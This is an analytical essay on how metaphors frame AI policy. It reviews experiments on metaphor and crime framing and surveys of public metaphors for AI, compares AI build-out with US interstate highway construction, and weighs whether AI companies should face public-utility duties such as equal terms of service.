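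Two experiments that found no effect are just as informative. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report with no metaphor in it. Enforcement was proposed by 64 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of the other, so merely having the word in mind made no difference. In the other experiment, the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first, and people chose whether to look into schools, the economy, the police or the prisons. The metaphor had no effect on their choice. When it had come first, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose the police or the prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret whatever they read next. Readers mostly didn't notice its influence. Only 3 per cent of the students mentioned the metaphor, and nearly all the others said the statistics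 had influenced them.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky stress that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8. I would not make much of that comparison, because the parties differed little on this question, which was about a fictional city. The format of the question also seems to have mattered more than the metaphor. About 62 per cent of people favoured enforcement when they proposed their own solution, but only 30 per cent chose the police or the prisons from the list of four issues. These were different tasks with different participants, but a gap of that size makes the beast and virus metaphors look less powerful.

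The effect was smaller in a larger sample. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that when 939 people ranked ready-made policies, 42 per cent of the beast group put an enforcement policy first, compared with 31 per cent of the virus group.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to find this effect. They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor, the virus metaphor or both had influenced people. They also noted that the rest of the report was full of phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could reinforce either metaphor. They added a version that called crime "a problem" and a set of texts without the supporting phrases. In two of their four experiments, they also asked people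 for their views beforehand.

Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in the Netherlands or the United States. Reading about crime increased people's support for enforcement whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small one. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 967 participants to detect a small effect, and recruited enough for the fourth experiment.

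Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, answered with new experiments. They found that people's understanding of one of the policy options had shifted since 2011, so classifying the answers in the old way could obscure the result. They also reanalysed another laboratory's data and found a metaphor effect once they allowed for current attitudes to crime. The shift in meaning is a fair point, but the reanalysis is weaker evidence because researchers who already have the data can choose among many adjustments. From the whole exchange, I think a one-word metaphor can sometimes change people's answers, but the effect is probably small and easily disappears when the text, the question or the year changes.

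### What people say AI is like

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) examines which metaphors Americans use for AI. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people a month, in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and asked them to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They removed answers that resembled ChatGPT's own, which left about 11,800. They used software to sort these into clusters, then merged the clusters by hand into 20 groups.

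The most common groups of analogies were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent), followed by an assistant and a robot. No group consisted of weapons, roads or utilities. The closest to a job-replacing machine was the thief (0.5 per cent), which covered both copying artists' work and taking jobs.

Americans may still see AI as a weapon or a utility, since the survey asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", which invites answers about mechanism, such as brains and search engines. Somebody who fears AI as a weapon might still say that it works like a calculator. About a tenth of the answers also fitted none of the 20 groups. The survey does suggest that mainly experts and politicians compare AI to highways, bombs and harvesters.

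Cheng and colleagues also asked how much people trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The kind of metaphor someone chose explained another 3 per cent, and how warm, competent and human-like the metaphor made AI seem explained another 6 per cent. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, and people who called it a god or a brain trusted it more. But the survey can't show whether the metaphors affected trust, because people who already distrusted AI companies may have called AI a thief for that reason.

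### Does the wording change views of AI?

An experiment can separate the two. Over the period of the survey, the share of metaphors that made AI seem human rose by about a third, and critics worry that such language leads people to expect too much of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles about large language models, the kind behind chatbots, or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. Participants read either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

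The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the versions on 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. On 12 of them, the data favoured no meaningful effect of wording, and the result for the other was inconclusive. Two earlier studies they cite also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related wording on judgements of AI products.

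The researchers also needed to know whether anything could change people's minds in one sitting, so they had 97 people read three unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which they called the Doomsday packet. The articles include a warning that AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". These readers' view of AI's effect on society became 0.4 points more negative on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The questions about testing differed before and after, which alone could have changed the scores, but confidence rose on the same questions in all four other groups. Expectations about AI replacing human work didn't change.

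A few pages of alarming material shifted opinion by about a tenth of the scale, and only on some topics. The nuclear comparison was one passage among many in the packet, so we can't isolate its effect, and Hou and colleagues did not survey the same people again weeks later. The results suggest that the content of an argument about AI matters more than its vocabulary.

### Are critics of metaphor right to worry?

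The experiments give little support to the view, held by some critics, that the wrong metaphor can do enormous damage. The effects ranged from zero to about 20 percentage points, measured on the first answers people gave after reading a short text. The criminologist George Kelling made a stronger claim about a serial rapist who attacked 11 girls over 15 months while the police kept what they knew to themselves in order to trap him. Kelling thought the police were so committed to the idea of hunting a criminal that they neglected to warn the public. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that he called the girls victims "not only of a rapist, but of a metaphor".

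But Kelling was describing an institution, where police officers who think of their work as hunting have trained for it, organised their departments around it and won promotion by it, not someone who has just read a paragraph. Similarly, Maas writes that the US military treated the internet for over a decade as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and that this expanded its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. A judge who decides that a chatbot is like a search engine can also change a company's legal liability in a single ruling, even if the same comparison would barely change the average survey respondent's opinion. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's participants were students and online workers, and Hou and colleagues recruited theirs from a survey website, so neither team measured how judges or officials respond.

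The institutional examples have the opposite weakness, because their outcomes are visible but the causes are much harder to show. Military leaders who wanted a larger role in cybersecurity had good reason to like a word that made the internet sound like territory, so the metaphor may have helped them justify a decision they would have made anyway. The example of Moses's bridges has the same problem.

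There is even less evidence on the comparisons of AI with infrastructure, weapons and labour-saving machines. None of these experiments tested the three against one another, and Hou and colleagues note that few controlled experiments have measured how language affects views of AI. A useful experiment would give every group the same facts about the same AI system and change only the comparison, with a neutral version as a control. Participants would then answer questions about specific policies, such as a duty to serve all customers, limits on who may hold the model's weights, and compensation for workers who lose their jobs, and they would answer them again a month later.

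## Is the building of AI like the building of urban highways?

In January 2025 OpenAI compared AI with the car and the American highway system to argue for building quickly. Ten days later a critic used the same highways to argue for more caution. Both arguments have a basis in history, because the interstate highways made the United States richer but also forced hundreds of thousands of households out of their homes. Whether either lesson applies to AI depends on why the highways had these effects.

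### How the interstates came through the cities

In 1956 Congress approved the Interstate Highway System, a network of some 42,500 miles (68,000 km) of fast roads. The federal government paid 90 per cent of the cost, but state highway departments chose the routes with local officials, as Mohl (2002) explains in *The Interstates and the Cities*. The roads didn't have to run through the middle of cities. President Eisenhower's public works adviser wanted to drop the urban sections, which cost as much as $16 million a mile, compared with an average of $1 million between cities. By the adviser's account, Eisenhower said in 1960 that routes through congested areas went against his wishes. But maps of those routes had helped persuade Congress to approve the programme, and construction went ahead.

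The US Department of Transportation estimates that the programme displaced over 475,000 households and 1 million people between 1957 and 1977, according to NBC News. Most of the households lived in low-income urban areas with many residents of colour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The totals are uncertain because governments kept poor records. In Houston, neither the city nor the state has a complete list of the demolished buildings and their occupants, so the Baker Institute's *Houston's Freeways* had to identify most of them itself.

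In *Displacement and Infrastructure Provision*, the economist Valenzuela-Casasempere (2026) tried to count the displaced people directly. He mapped the addresses in the 1950 census and looked for homes in the path of the roads that states later built. About 456,000 people lived in homes that interstate construction destroyed between 1956 and 1970. This is less than half the official figure, but it covers a shorter period and only metropolitan areas, and it leaves out anyone who moved into the path of a road after 1950.

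Black and poor neighbourhoods bore much of the destruction partly because, Mohl writes, Black residents lived mostly where housing was oldest, land was cheapest and organised opposition was weakest. City leaders also wanted to clear those areas, and the interstates let them do it mostly with federal money. A 1957 official design guide, quoted in SSTI's *Reworking the “greatest public works project in history”* (2023), suggested routing roads through "blighted" areas "in coordination with slum clearance and redevelopment programs". In Miami, planners rejected a route along an abandoned railway and ran Interstate 95 through Overtown, the centre of the city's Black community, partly to leave room for the business district to grow. One interchange there destroyed the homes of about 10,000 people. The Los Angeles Times' *The racist history of America’s interstate highway boom* (2021) reports that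 Nashville officials added a curve to Interstate 40 to avoid a white community.

Some of this was deliberate. Mohl quotes a former federal highway official who said in 1972 that the urban interstates had given cities a good opportunity to get rid of the local Black district, using a slur for it. Cheap land might still explain most of the pattern, so Valenzuela-Casasempere compared the finished roads with the routes that federal engineers had proposed in 1955 mainly to keep costs down. People living along the unbuilt proposed routes did not differ systematically from other residents. The bias arose where states departed from the federal plan. This evidence, drawn from census addresses and official maps, is stronger than any about Moses's parkway bridges. But it can't show why an engineer moved a particular road, because avoiding angry, well-connected homeowners would produce the same pattern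 as trying to remove Black ones.

Displaced people died about a month earlier on average than neighbours who lived 100 to 200 metres from the road, as did people within 100 metres of it who kept their homes. The death records cover only 1988 to 2007, so they miss anyone the upheaval killed before then. In the 1960s some states began to pay moving expenses, which averaged $110 in 1967, and the effect on lifespan disappeared among people displaced under these laws. This is a surprisingly large result for such a small sum, and part of it may be due to the advice on finding a new home that the laws also provided, although only 15 per cent of displaced people found housing that way.

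The benefits were large too. *Highways and Globalization* (Jaworski, Kitchens and Nigai, 2023) uses a model of trade within and beyond the United States to estimate that removing the interstates would cut real GDP by $421 billion to $578 billion. But these gains came from the network as a whole and don't justify each route within it. *Freeway Revolts!* (Brinkman and Lin, 2022) estimates from Chicago data that a neighbourhood beside a freeway is 18 per cent less pleasant to live in than it would otherwise be. Brinkman and Lin attribute about half the total harm to the barrier a freeway puts between neighbours, with noise and pollution among the other causes. They conclude that building the roads farther from city centres, or reducing their harm from the start, would probably have increased the programme's net benefits.

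### The revolts and the Embarcadero Freeway

Protests against the roads spread to at least 50 cities, and a short government survey in 1967 and 1968 recorded 123 revolts. Protesters started with little power. The law required a public hearing, but the federal highway chief said in 1965 that hearings were meant to give out information, not to be referendums. Mohl finds that in the successful revolts, neighbourhoods united across class and race, had help from politicians and newspapers, went to court, and finally got a judge or senior official to cancel the road.

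Brinkman and Lin measured the result by comparing the freeways that states built with the 1955 plan. Near city centres, the correlation between a neighbourhood's distance from the planned road and its distance from the finished one fell from 0.85 for the earliest roads to 0.68 by 1993, so builders departed further from the plan over time. The later roads also increasingly ran through neighbourhoods with more Black residents and lower levels of education, perhaps because people there were less able to use the new rights to object. New Orleans shows how this could happen. White preservationists saved the French Quarter from a riverfront expressway but cared little about another one a mile away that sent a stable Black neighbourhood into decline.

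San Francisco's dispute over the Embarcadero Freeway is useful because it ran from the first plans to the removal of the road. California planned a double-decked freeway along the city's waterfront to connect its two major bridges. Public anger grew from 1956 as construction cut the city off from its harbour. State law required local approval to close a street, which gave the city's Board of Supervisors a veto over freeways. The board used it in 1959, and by then the city had halted seven of ten proposed freeways, according to SPUR's *Issue 489* (2010). About 1.2 miles (1.9 km) of the Embarcadero Freeway had already been built, and it carried some 60,000 cars a day at its peak.

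The supervisors voted to demolish this stub in 1970, 1980 and 1985, but regional and state bodies did not back them (Cervero, Kang and Shively, 2008, *From Elevated Freeways to Surface Boulevards*). The 1985 plan would have cost $171 million, most of it federal money. The city's voters rejected it in 1986 after merchants warned of gridlock, according to Reclaiming Old West Broad's *San Francisco Embarcadero*. The earthquake of October 1989 then damaged the freeway and forced it to close. Traffic was bad at first but soon recovered, and demolition was far cheaper than repair. The city tore the freeway down in 1991. By 2000 the boulevard that replaced it carried about 26,000 cars a day and a new tram line about 20,000 passengers, according to Garrick and Billings's *Case Studies of the Access and Mobility Impact of Freeway Removal*. Developers had built or begun about 7,000 homes on the land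 that the demolition freed.

So people could reverse the decision, but only after more than thirty years and an earthquake. Before 1989 voters believed that the city couldn't manage without the road, and nobody could prove them wrong while it was open. Location also mattered. The Central Freeway, damaged in the same earthquake, ran through Hayes Valley, a moderate-income neighbourhood with less political influence than the downtown waterfront. Its replacement boulevard opened about sixteen years after the earthquake. Between 1996 and 2006, as the city took down most of the freeway, flat prices in the area rose from 66 to 91 per cent of the city average, so the people who had lived beside it didn't necessarily benefit from its removal.

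Removal is also much harder when a city needs to keep the traffic. Boston moved its central freeway into a tunnel for about $15 billion, roughly five times the original estimate. Old routes also still displace people. The Los Angeles Times' *Freeways force out residents in communities of color — again* examined 22 large projects since 1991 that took more than 6,300 homes. Nearly two-thirds of the displacement came from projects that disproportionately affected Black and Latino neighbourhoods, mostly because planners were widening freeways in dense parts of cities.

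### Two lessons from the same roads

OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), a policy document that the company calls its Economic Blueprint, begins its argument with cars. Britain had some of the earliest cars, but the Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of each one with a flag and limited it to 4 miles (6 km) an hour. The United States improved its roads instead, and the federal government "cleared the way" with a national highway system. Following this example, OpenAI wants Washington to lead on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Companies that volunteered to test their models with the government would, in return, be exempt from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wants clear rules for users, since "developers and users are the ones behind the wheel".

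This history supports a weaker conclusion than the one OpenAI draws. Parliament wrote the Red Flag Act for steam engines on roads, two decades before the first practical petrol cars. It exempted light vehicles in 1896, so the act could have held back British motoring for only about a decade. The interstates can't have rescued a young car industry either, because Americans bought 7.4 million new cars in 1955, the year before Congress approved the system. OpenAI may mean the older national highways of the 1920s, but the states built those, with federal help.

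Washington also left the states to choose the interstate routes, and the states' departures from the federal plan hurt vulnerable neighbourhoods most. This supports national rules. But the national rule that helped displaced people most was a 1971 law that set a standard duty to help people relocate on every federal project, replacing a patchwork of state schemes with a stronger obligation on the builder. By contrast, OpenAI's proposal would remove state obligations in exchange for tests that a company could decline.

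OpenAI also changes its own part in the comparison. According to Places Journal's *Highways and Horizons*, the message of General Motors' Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair was that the government would build the roads and the company would sell the cars. OpenAI is the carmaker when it asks for freedom from regulation, but it seems to be the road builder, with its customers as the drivers, when it talks about responsibility. Yet a carmaker is answerable for faulty brakes however badly people drive. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in its reply *Star-Spangled AI*, accuses OpenAI of wanting users to bear primary liability for harm. That overstates the document, in which OpenAI asks that rules cover users as well as builders, but the driving metaphor does point in that direction.

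Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, replied ten days later in *The Ugliest Thing San Francisco Ever Built* (2025), a phrase people have used of the Embarcadero Freeway. He wrote that Boston and San Francisco take pride in the roads that are no longer there. He thinks the highway metaphor serves mainly to convey speed and scale, and to discourage politicians from holding the road builders to account. He fears that governments will again put technology ahead of the neighbourhoods, schools and public services that people already depend on.

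Salvaggio's most useful contribution is to separate two meanings of "AI infrastructure". Support infrastructure is what AI needs, such as data centres, electricity, water and a steady supply of data. Emergent infrastructure is the layer of models that the industry promises other businesses and public services will rely on. People can see a data centre and object to it, but it is much harder to hold a public hearing on a technology that is still a promise. Salvaggio also complained that OpenAI left schools and local governments to work out what the product was for. This was a fair criticism of OpenAI's document, but it is now a weaker criticism of the technology, since AI has become far more useful since January 2025.

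Salvaggio also compares a language model's word choices to paths through a city, which can follow boundaries drawn by prejudice. This part of his argument is less convincing. State officials chose highway routes from maps, whereas a model picks up its biases mostly from its training data. A developer can also retrain a model or change its instructions without compensating homeowners. Bias in models deserves attention, but the history of the interstates does little to explain how it arises or how to fix it.

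### What companies are building

The physical build-out of AI is on the scale of a highway programme. OpenAI (2025) told the US government in October that six sites in its Stargate project had nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and would take more than $400 billion of investment in three years. Congress approved a highway programme of about $26 billion in 1956, roughly $300 billion in today's money. The historian Lewis Mumford remarked soon after the vote that the most charitable assumption was that Americans hadn't the faintest notion what they were doing. The big difference is that the money for the data centres is mainly private, so no legislature had to vote for the whole plan.

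Opposition has grown quickly. By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centre construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It stops permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more, while the state writes rules to protect electricity customers, the grid, the environment and local communities (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). Some legislators think this is too weak, and in early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

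Other places have gone further than a pause. Urbano (2026) reports in *Data Centers* that in September, Woodford County adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban, and Prince William County in Virginia moved to stop developers building data centres "by right", meaning without special approval for each project. Eight more jurisdictions approved moratoriums in the same week.

These measures have so far had little effect on the total amount of data center construction. More than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, with a combined 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. This count probably understates the bans' effect, because it leaves out projects that developers never proposed. Local governments increasingly act before anyone has applied to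 build, as Data Center Watch (2026) noted in *Briefing 09/24/2026*. Even so, the bans have stopped much less than San Francisco did when it blocked seven freeways out of ten. A freeway to the city's waterfront had to go through the city, so the city could block it, whereas a company that meets a ban in one county can often build in the next.

Local bans on data centers could repeat the worst side effect of the freeway revolts, which was that later roads went to communities with less power to resist. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Turner Lee and West argue that governments need to hold the companies accountable. The highway history supports them, because a local ban protects only the place that passes it, while a state or national standard also covers neighboring counties.

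Money matters as much as noise to a community deciding whether to accept a data centre. A utility that builds power lines and generating plants for a new data centre recovers the cost from its customers, and regulators decide how much of it the data centre must pay. If they set the charge too low, or the company uses less power than it forecast, households can pay for equipment they never needed. The local government gains property tax, unless it has waived the tax to attract the project. OpenAI forecast in 2024 that its data centres would directly create 4,000 jobs per state and tens of thousands more indirectly, but it wanted those projects approved, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. Salvaggio asks whether a hospital or a museum would do as much for the local economy, which is the right comparison for a town with one large site to offer.

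Cuyahoga County in Ohio, which includes Cleveland, has published tips to help officials recognise a data centre application, because developers may describe the project vaguely as "light industrial". Residents can't organise against a data centre if they don't know one is planned, and in this respect some communities have less warning than Overtown did.

### What corresponds to the razed neighbourhood?

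The first comparison in the five-step test is between urban interstates and data centres, and it concerns only support infrastructure. It treats location as a choice, so it supports Winner's claim about flexible technologies, not his claim about inherently political ones. Several causes combined to produce the destruction in the cities. A road had to run unbroken from the suburbs to the centre, so it had to cross somebody's neighbourhood. The state could force owners to sell, the federal government paid almost the whole bill, and the people on the cheapest land had the least power to object.

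Data centres share only some of these causes. They need land, power and a fast data connection, but they can stand on an empty plot at the edge of a town, and a company normally has to buy the land from a willing seller. Building them therefore has no close equivalent to the razing of neighbourhoods for highways. New power lines are a partial exception, because utilities can often compel owners to give up land for them.

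People who live beside a data centre that brings constant noise or generator exhaust are closer to the people who lived within 100 metres of an interstate and kept their homes. Valenzuela-Casasempere found that living that close to an interstate shortened people's lives about as much as being evicted by the state. Those who kept their homes received no relocation payments, because they had not been displaced. The harm from data centres could be very different in size, and the highway figures can't predict it. They do show that a compensation scheme limited to people who lose their homes can exclude others who are harmed about as much.

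The harm from a freeway fades almost completely within 2.4 miles (3.9 km), by Brinkman and Lin's estimate, but a utility can spread the cost of a data centre over everyone it serves. A household 100 miles from the site might pay for it every month and get none of its tax revenue. Spreading the cost makes each household's share smaller and harder to notice, and it makes a county council the wrong body to deal with the problem.

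The highway research offers a method for testing whether data centres also follow the racial pattern of the interstates. Researchers would need to compare the people who lived near each site before construction with those who lived near sites the company considered and dropped. A map of current residents isn't enough, because the data centres may have changed who lives nearby. If the two groups of earlier residents were similar, the companies' choices would not be adding a bias of their own, even if poorer people tended to live near cheap land everywhere.

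### Is the lock-in in the buildings or the software?

The interstates are also a famous case of lock-in. The roads lasted, and so did everything people built because of them, including suburbs, shopping centres and office parks that commuters could reach only by car. Some of the change began before the interstates existed, since public transport journeys halved between 1945 and 1955, but each new suburb gave more people a reason to defend the roads.

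A data centre doesn't reorganise the land around it in this way. It employs few people once it is running, and nobody depends on it to get to work. If it closes, the owner can sell the building or clear the site, whereas a city that removes a freeway has to find another way to move tens of thousands of cars. The dependence on a data centre is mostly financial. A county that relies on the tax revenue will be reluctant to lose it, and a utility that has built a power station to serve the site will need to recover the cost for decades, even if demand for AI falls.

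Software dependence is a better parallel here. When a business or a school builds its work around one company's model, it writes programs that connect to that model, trains staff to use it, and may stop hiring people who could do the work without it. These commitments correspond to the suburbs built around highways. The dependence grows through many decisions, each of which makes the next more sensible. The emergent infrastructure that Salvaggio describes could therefore become hard to reverse even if every data centre were well sited.

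AI models differ from highways in two important ways. Switching models can be much easier than moving a suburb, especially when several companies sell similar models and open-weight ones are available. But a company can change or withdraw a model that its customers depend on, while a road stays much the same from year to year. The comparison with roads doesn't settle how far the law should protect those customers, which is a question about access and ownership.

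San Francisco's voters overestimated how much they needed the Embarcadero Freeway, and learned only after it closed that other streets could take the traffic. An organisation that relies on an AI model can test its dependence deliberately, by doing a task for a month with a different model, or with none, and recording what goes wrong.

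## Should AI be run as a public utility?

A school that builds its lessons around one company's AI model depends on that company much as a factory depends on its electricity supplier. In most of the United States, the electricity supplier has to connect the factory, and a state regulator decides how much the supplier may charge. But an AI company can turn customers away, raise its prices or withdraw a model whenever its contracts allow. People who describe AI as infrastructure often want AI companies to follow rules like those for electricity suppliers. Whether those rules suit AI depends on what kind of infrastructure it is and how easily customers can switch to another company.

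### What makes something infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996) developed their definition of infrastructure in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* while studying a failed computer system that was meant to link about 1,400 biologists who worked on the same species of worm. Most of the people they interviewed liked the system, but most never signed on, and many turned to the World Wide Web instead. Star and Ruhleder concluded that a thing becomes infrastructure only in relation to what people do with it. A cook, for example, uses the water supply to make dinner, while a plumber sees it as something to repair.

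They listed eight features of infrastructure. It sits inside other structures, works without being reassembled for each task, and reaches beyond a single place or event. People learn it by joining a group that already uses it, and it and the group's habits shape each other. It follows standards and grows on top of older systems, as optical fibre follows old railway lines. People notice it mostly when it breaks.

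By this test, AI is already infrastructure for a programmer who uses a coding assistant all day and notices it only during an outage, but it is still a new tool to learn for a hospital trying out the same assistant. Star and Ruhleder warned that talking loosely about infrastructure can hide such differences and let one powerful group's plans become everyone's standard.

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2005) defines infrastructure in economic terms as something that many people can use at once without using it up, at least until it gets crowded. Most of the demand comes from people who use it to produce a wide range of other things, including things that nobody sells. Model weights fit this definition well, because running one copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. A data centre is more like a road, which drivers can share until rush hour.

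But Frischmann doesn't think all infrastructure should be open to everyone. If customers use it to make ordinary goods for sale, the main aim is to preserve competition among them. The case for open access is stronger when users produce benefits for people who don't pay, as basic research does. So a university lab that publishes its findings may have a better claim to guaranteed AI access than a startup selling contract software, although most proposals for AI begin with startups.

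### What utility law requires

Utility law includes several duties, and a company can have one without the others. *My Insanely Long Field Guide to Common Carriage, Public Utility, Public Forum* stresses that common carriage, public-utility regulation and price regulation are different, even though most utilities are common carriers.

Common carriers must serve everyone on equal terms. In *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, Ramzanali (2026) traced this rule in American communications for a Senate subcommittee. Samuel Morse's telegraph company promised in its 1846 bylaws to send messages in the order they arrived, "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", with exceptions such as government messages in an emergency. Connecticut extended its telegraph law to telephones in 1879 by adding the words "or telephone". In 1968 federal regulators ruled that AT&T could not discriminate against other companies'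 equipment on its network, which helped make room for the answering machine, fax machine and modem.

Regulators may also set prices, usually so that the company recovers its costs and earns a reasonable return. And the law may bar the company from competing with its customers. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so they could not favour their own coal over a competitor's.

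According to *From Private Bads to Public Goods*, an essay on Google, Facebook and Amazon, the common reason for these duties is that a private owner who controls something the public depends on has arbitrary power over it. Project DISCO's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* is more sceptical of regulation. It reserves the word "utility" for essential and usually identical commodities, such as water, that a company delivers over a costly network with government authorisation. Chatbots differ from one another too much to fit that definition easily.

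So calling AI infrastructure doesn't by itself justify any of these duties. Each one needs a further premise:

| Duty | What else has to be true of AI | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | People need the service, and companies refuse customers they could safely serve | Some refusals protect the public, such as refusing criminals |
| Equal terms | The company has a reason to favour some customers, and those it disfavours can't easily leave | Several companies sell similar models |
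| Price control | The company can keep prices well above cost, and a regulator can work out the cost | Costs and products change within months |
| Stay out of customers' business | Rules on equal terms would be too hard to enforce | A company that makes the model may also make the best product |

### The case for equal terms

The evidence for requiring equal terms is the strongest, because AI companies compete with their own customers. Windsurf, a startup, sold a coding assistant that ran largely on Anthropic's models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to those models. Anthropic's chief science officer said that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". But Anthropic also had its own coding assistant, Claude Code, which gave it a second reason to weaken Windsurf.

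Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026) uses this case to argue that companies selling access to models should not be able to discriminate unreasonably in price, speed or quality among customers in similar situations, including their own products. A company could still refuse terrorists or slow down spammers.

Such a rule might not have saved Windsurf's access, because Anthropic could have argued that a startup about to belong to its main competitor was not in a similar situation to other customers. Later events also support Anthropic's account of its motive. Another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July, and Windsurf regained access to Claude although it still competed with Claude Code.

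The contracts are a stronger argument for a rule than this one case. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build a competing product, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Google and OpenAI forbid customers to use their services or output to develop competing models. As Anthropic moves into legal and financial tools, more of its customers could end up selling a "competing product" without having changed anything.

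Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few companies dominate the lower layers. They would consider separating cloud computing from the layers above it, so that a cloud company would sell computing power as a utility sells electricity and would have no models of its own to favour. They see one advantage in separation over rules that require a cloud company to treat all its customers equally. A regulator can easily see whether a company owns a forbidden business, but has to investigate whether it slowed a competitor by half a second. They also suggest a common way for software to connect to models, so that a developer could switch from OpenAI to Google without rewriting an application.

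Separation would have drawbacks. Brookings opposes banning model companies from building applications because those companies' skills have produced useful products, especially in coding. Narechania and Sitaraman's cloud proposal would affect Google more than OpenAI, since Google owns a large cloud business and trains its own models.

### Are there enough suppliers?

Critics of utility rules reply that customers can leave. At the end of 2023 OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to models. Two years later it received 27 per cent, behind Anthropic with 40 per cent and ahead of Google with 21 per cent, according to estimates that Ramzanali and Rajan take from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. An electricity company could not lose its customers that fast, because a house has only one power line. In *Regulating Multisided Platforms*, Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2020) similarly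 argued that customers of internet platforms can often use several at once, which helps new companies enter.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have remained the three largest cloud companies, and their combined share has grown. They had 61 per cent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2023 and 63 per cent two years later (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), and 67 per cent by the second quarter of 2026 (CRN, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, 2026). New companies have also entered the market. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years (Synergy Research Group, *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*), and Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, *Cloud Market Share Q3*, 2026). But these figures cover ordinary websites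 and databases as well as AI, so they are only a rough guide to who controls the computing power that AI needs.

Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a quick succession of leaders can be as bad as one lasting monopoly. Each leader can exploit its customers for the few months it is ahead, and in a fast-moving field a short lead may become permanent, especially if models learn to improve themselves. OpenAI's early lead didn't last, which so far counts against short leads becoming permanent. But even in a market that looks competitive over three years, a startup that loses its supplier for three months may go bankrupt.

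Cherry (2015) compared American and Canadian telecommunications law and found that carriers' duty to serve had never depended on their having a monopoly, although opponents of regulation in both countries claimed it had. Competition therefore weakens the argument for price control much more than the argument for a duty to serve.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the kind behind the first ChatGPT, on a common test fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text) between November 2022 and October 2024. If a regulator had held hearings in 2022 to set a fair price, that price would have been out of date before the hearings ended. But these figures are for an old level of ability. A business whose competitors use the newest model may have to buy it too, and the price of the newest model need not fall.

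Rapid change is also a reason to worry that regulation would protect the companies currently in the lead. *Perils of Social Media as Public Utilities*, written about an earlier industry, warns that treating companies as essential facilities can make a claim of monopoly self-fulfilling. Narechania and Sitaraman think that AI's basic structure is stable enough to regulate even while the products change. The cloud figures support this view, but the rapid changes in market share among model companies do not. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* draws a related lesson from American telecommunications law, which treated telephones, broadcasting and cable as separate industries until digital technology merged them. A rule that defines "AI model" too precisely could become outdated in the same way.

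### Open weights as a way out

A developer whose supplier cuts it off can also switch to an open-weight model. Brookings points to cheap Chinese models whose coding abilities are close to those of American ones. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, estimated an 80 per cent chance that a startup approaching his firm uses a Chinese open model. That is one investor's impression, and in-house developers at large companies use these models much less.

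Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can replace regulation. Most people who run them still rent chips from the same few cloud companies, which can copy or undercut open products. In 2019 Amazon competed with the makers of MongoDB, an open-source database, by releasing a service based on it. Some licences for "open" models also forbid people to use the models to compete with the company that released them. These are good reasons to regulate cloud companies, but they don't show that a developer with an open model still needs protection from Anthropic.

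In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both pressed safety concerns about open-weight models, and critics accused them of wanting rules that would shut out competitors (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). If a government restricts open models for safety reasons, customers will have fewer alternatives, and the argument for making the remaining companies serve everyone equally will become stronger.

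### Publicly owned AI

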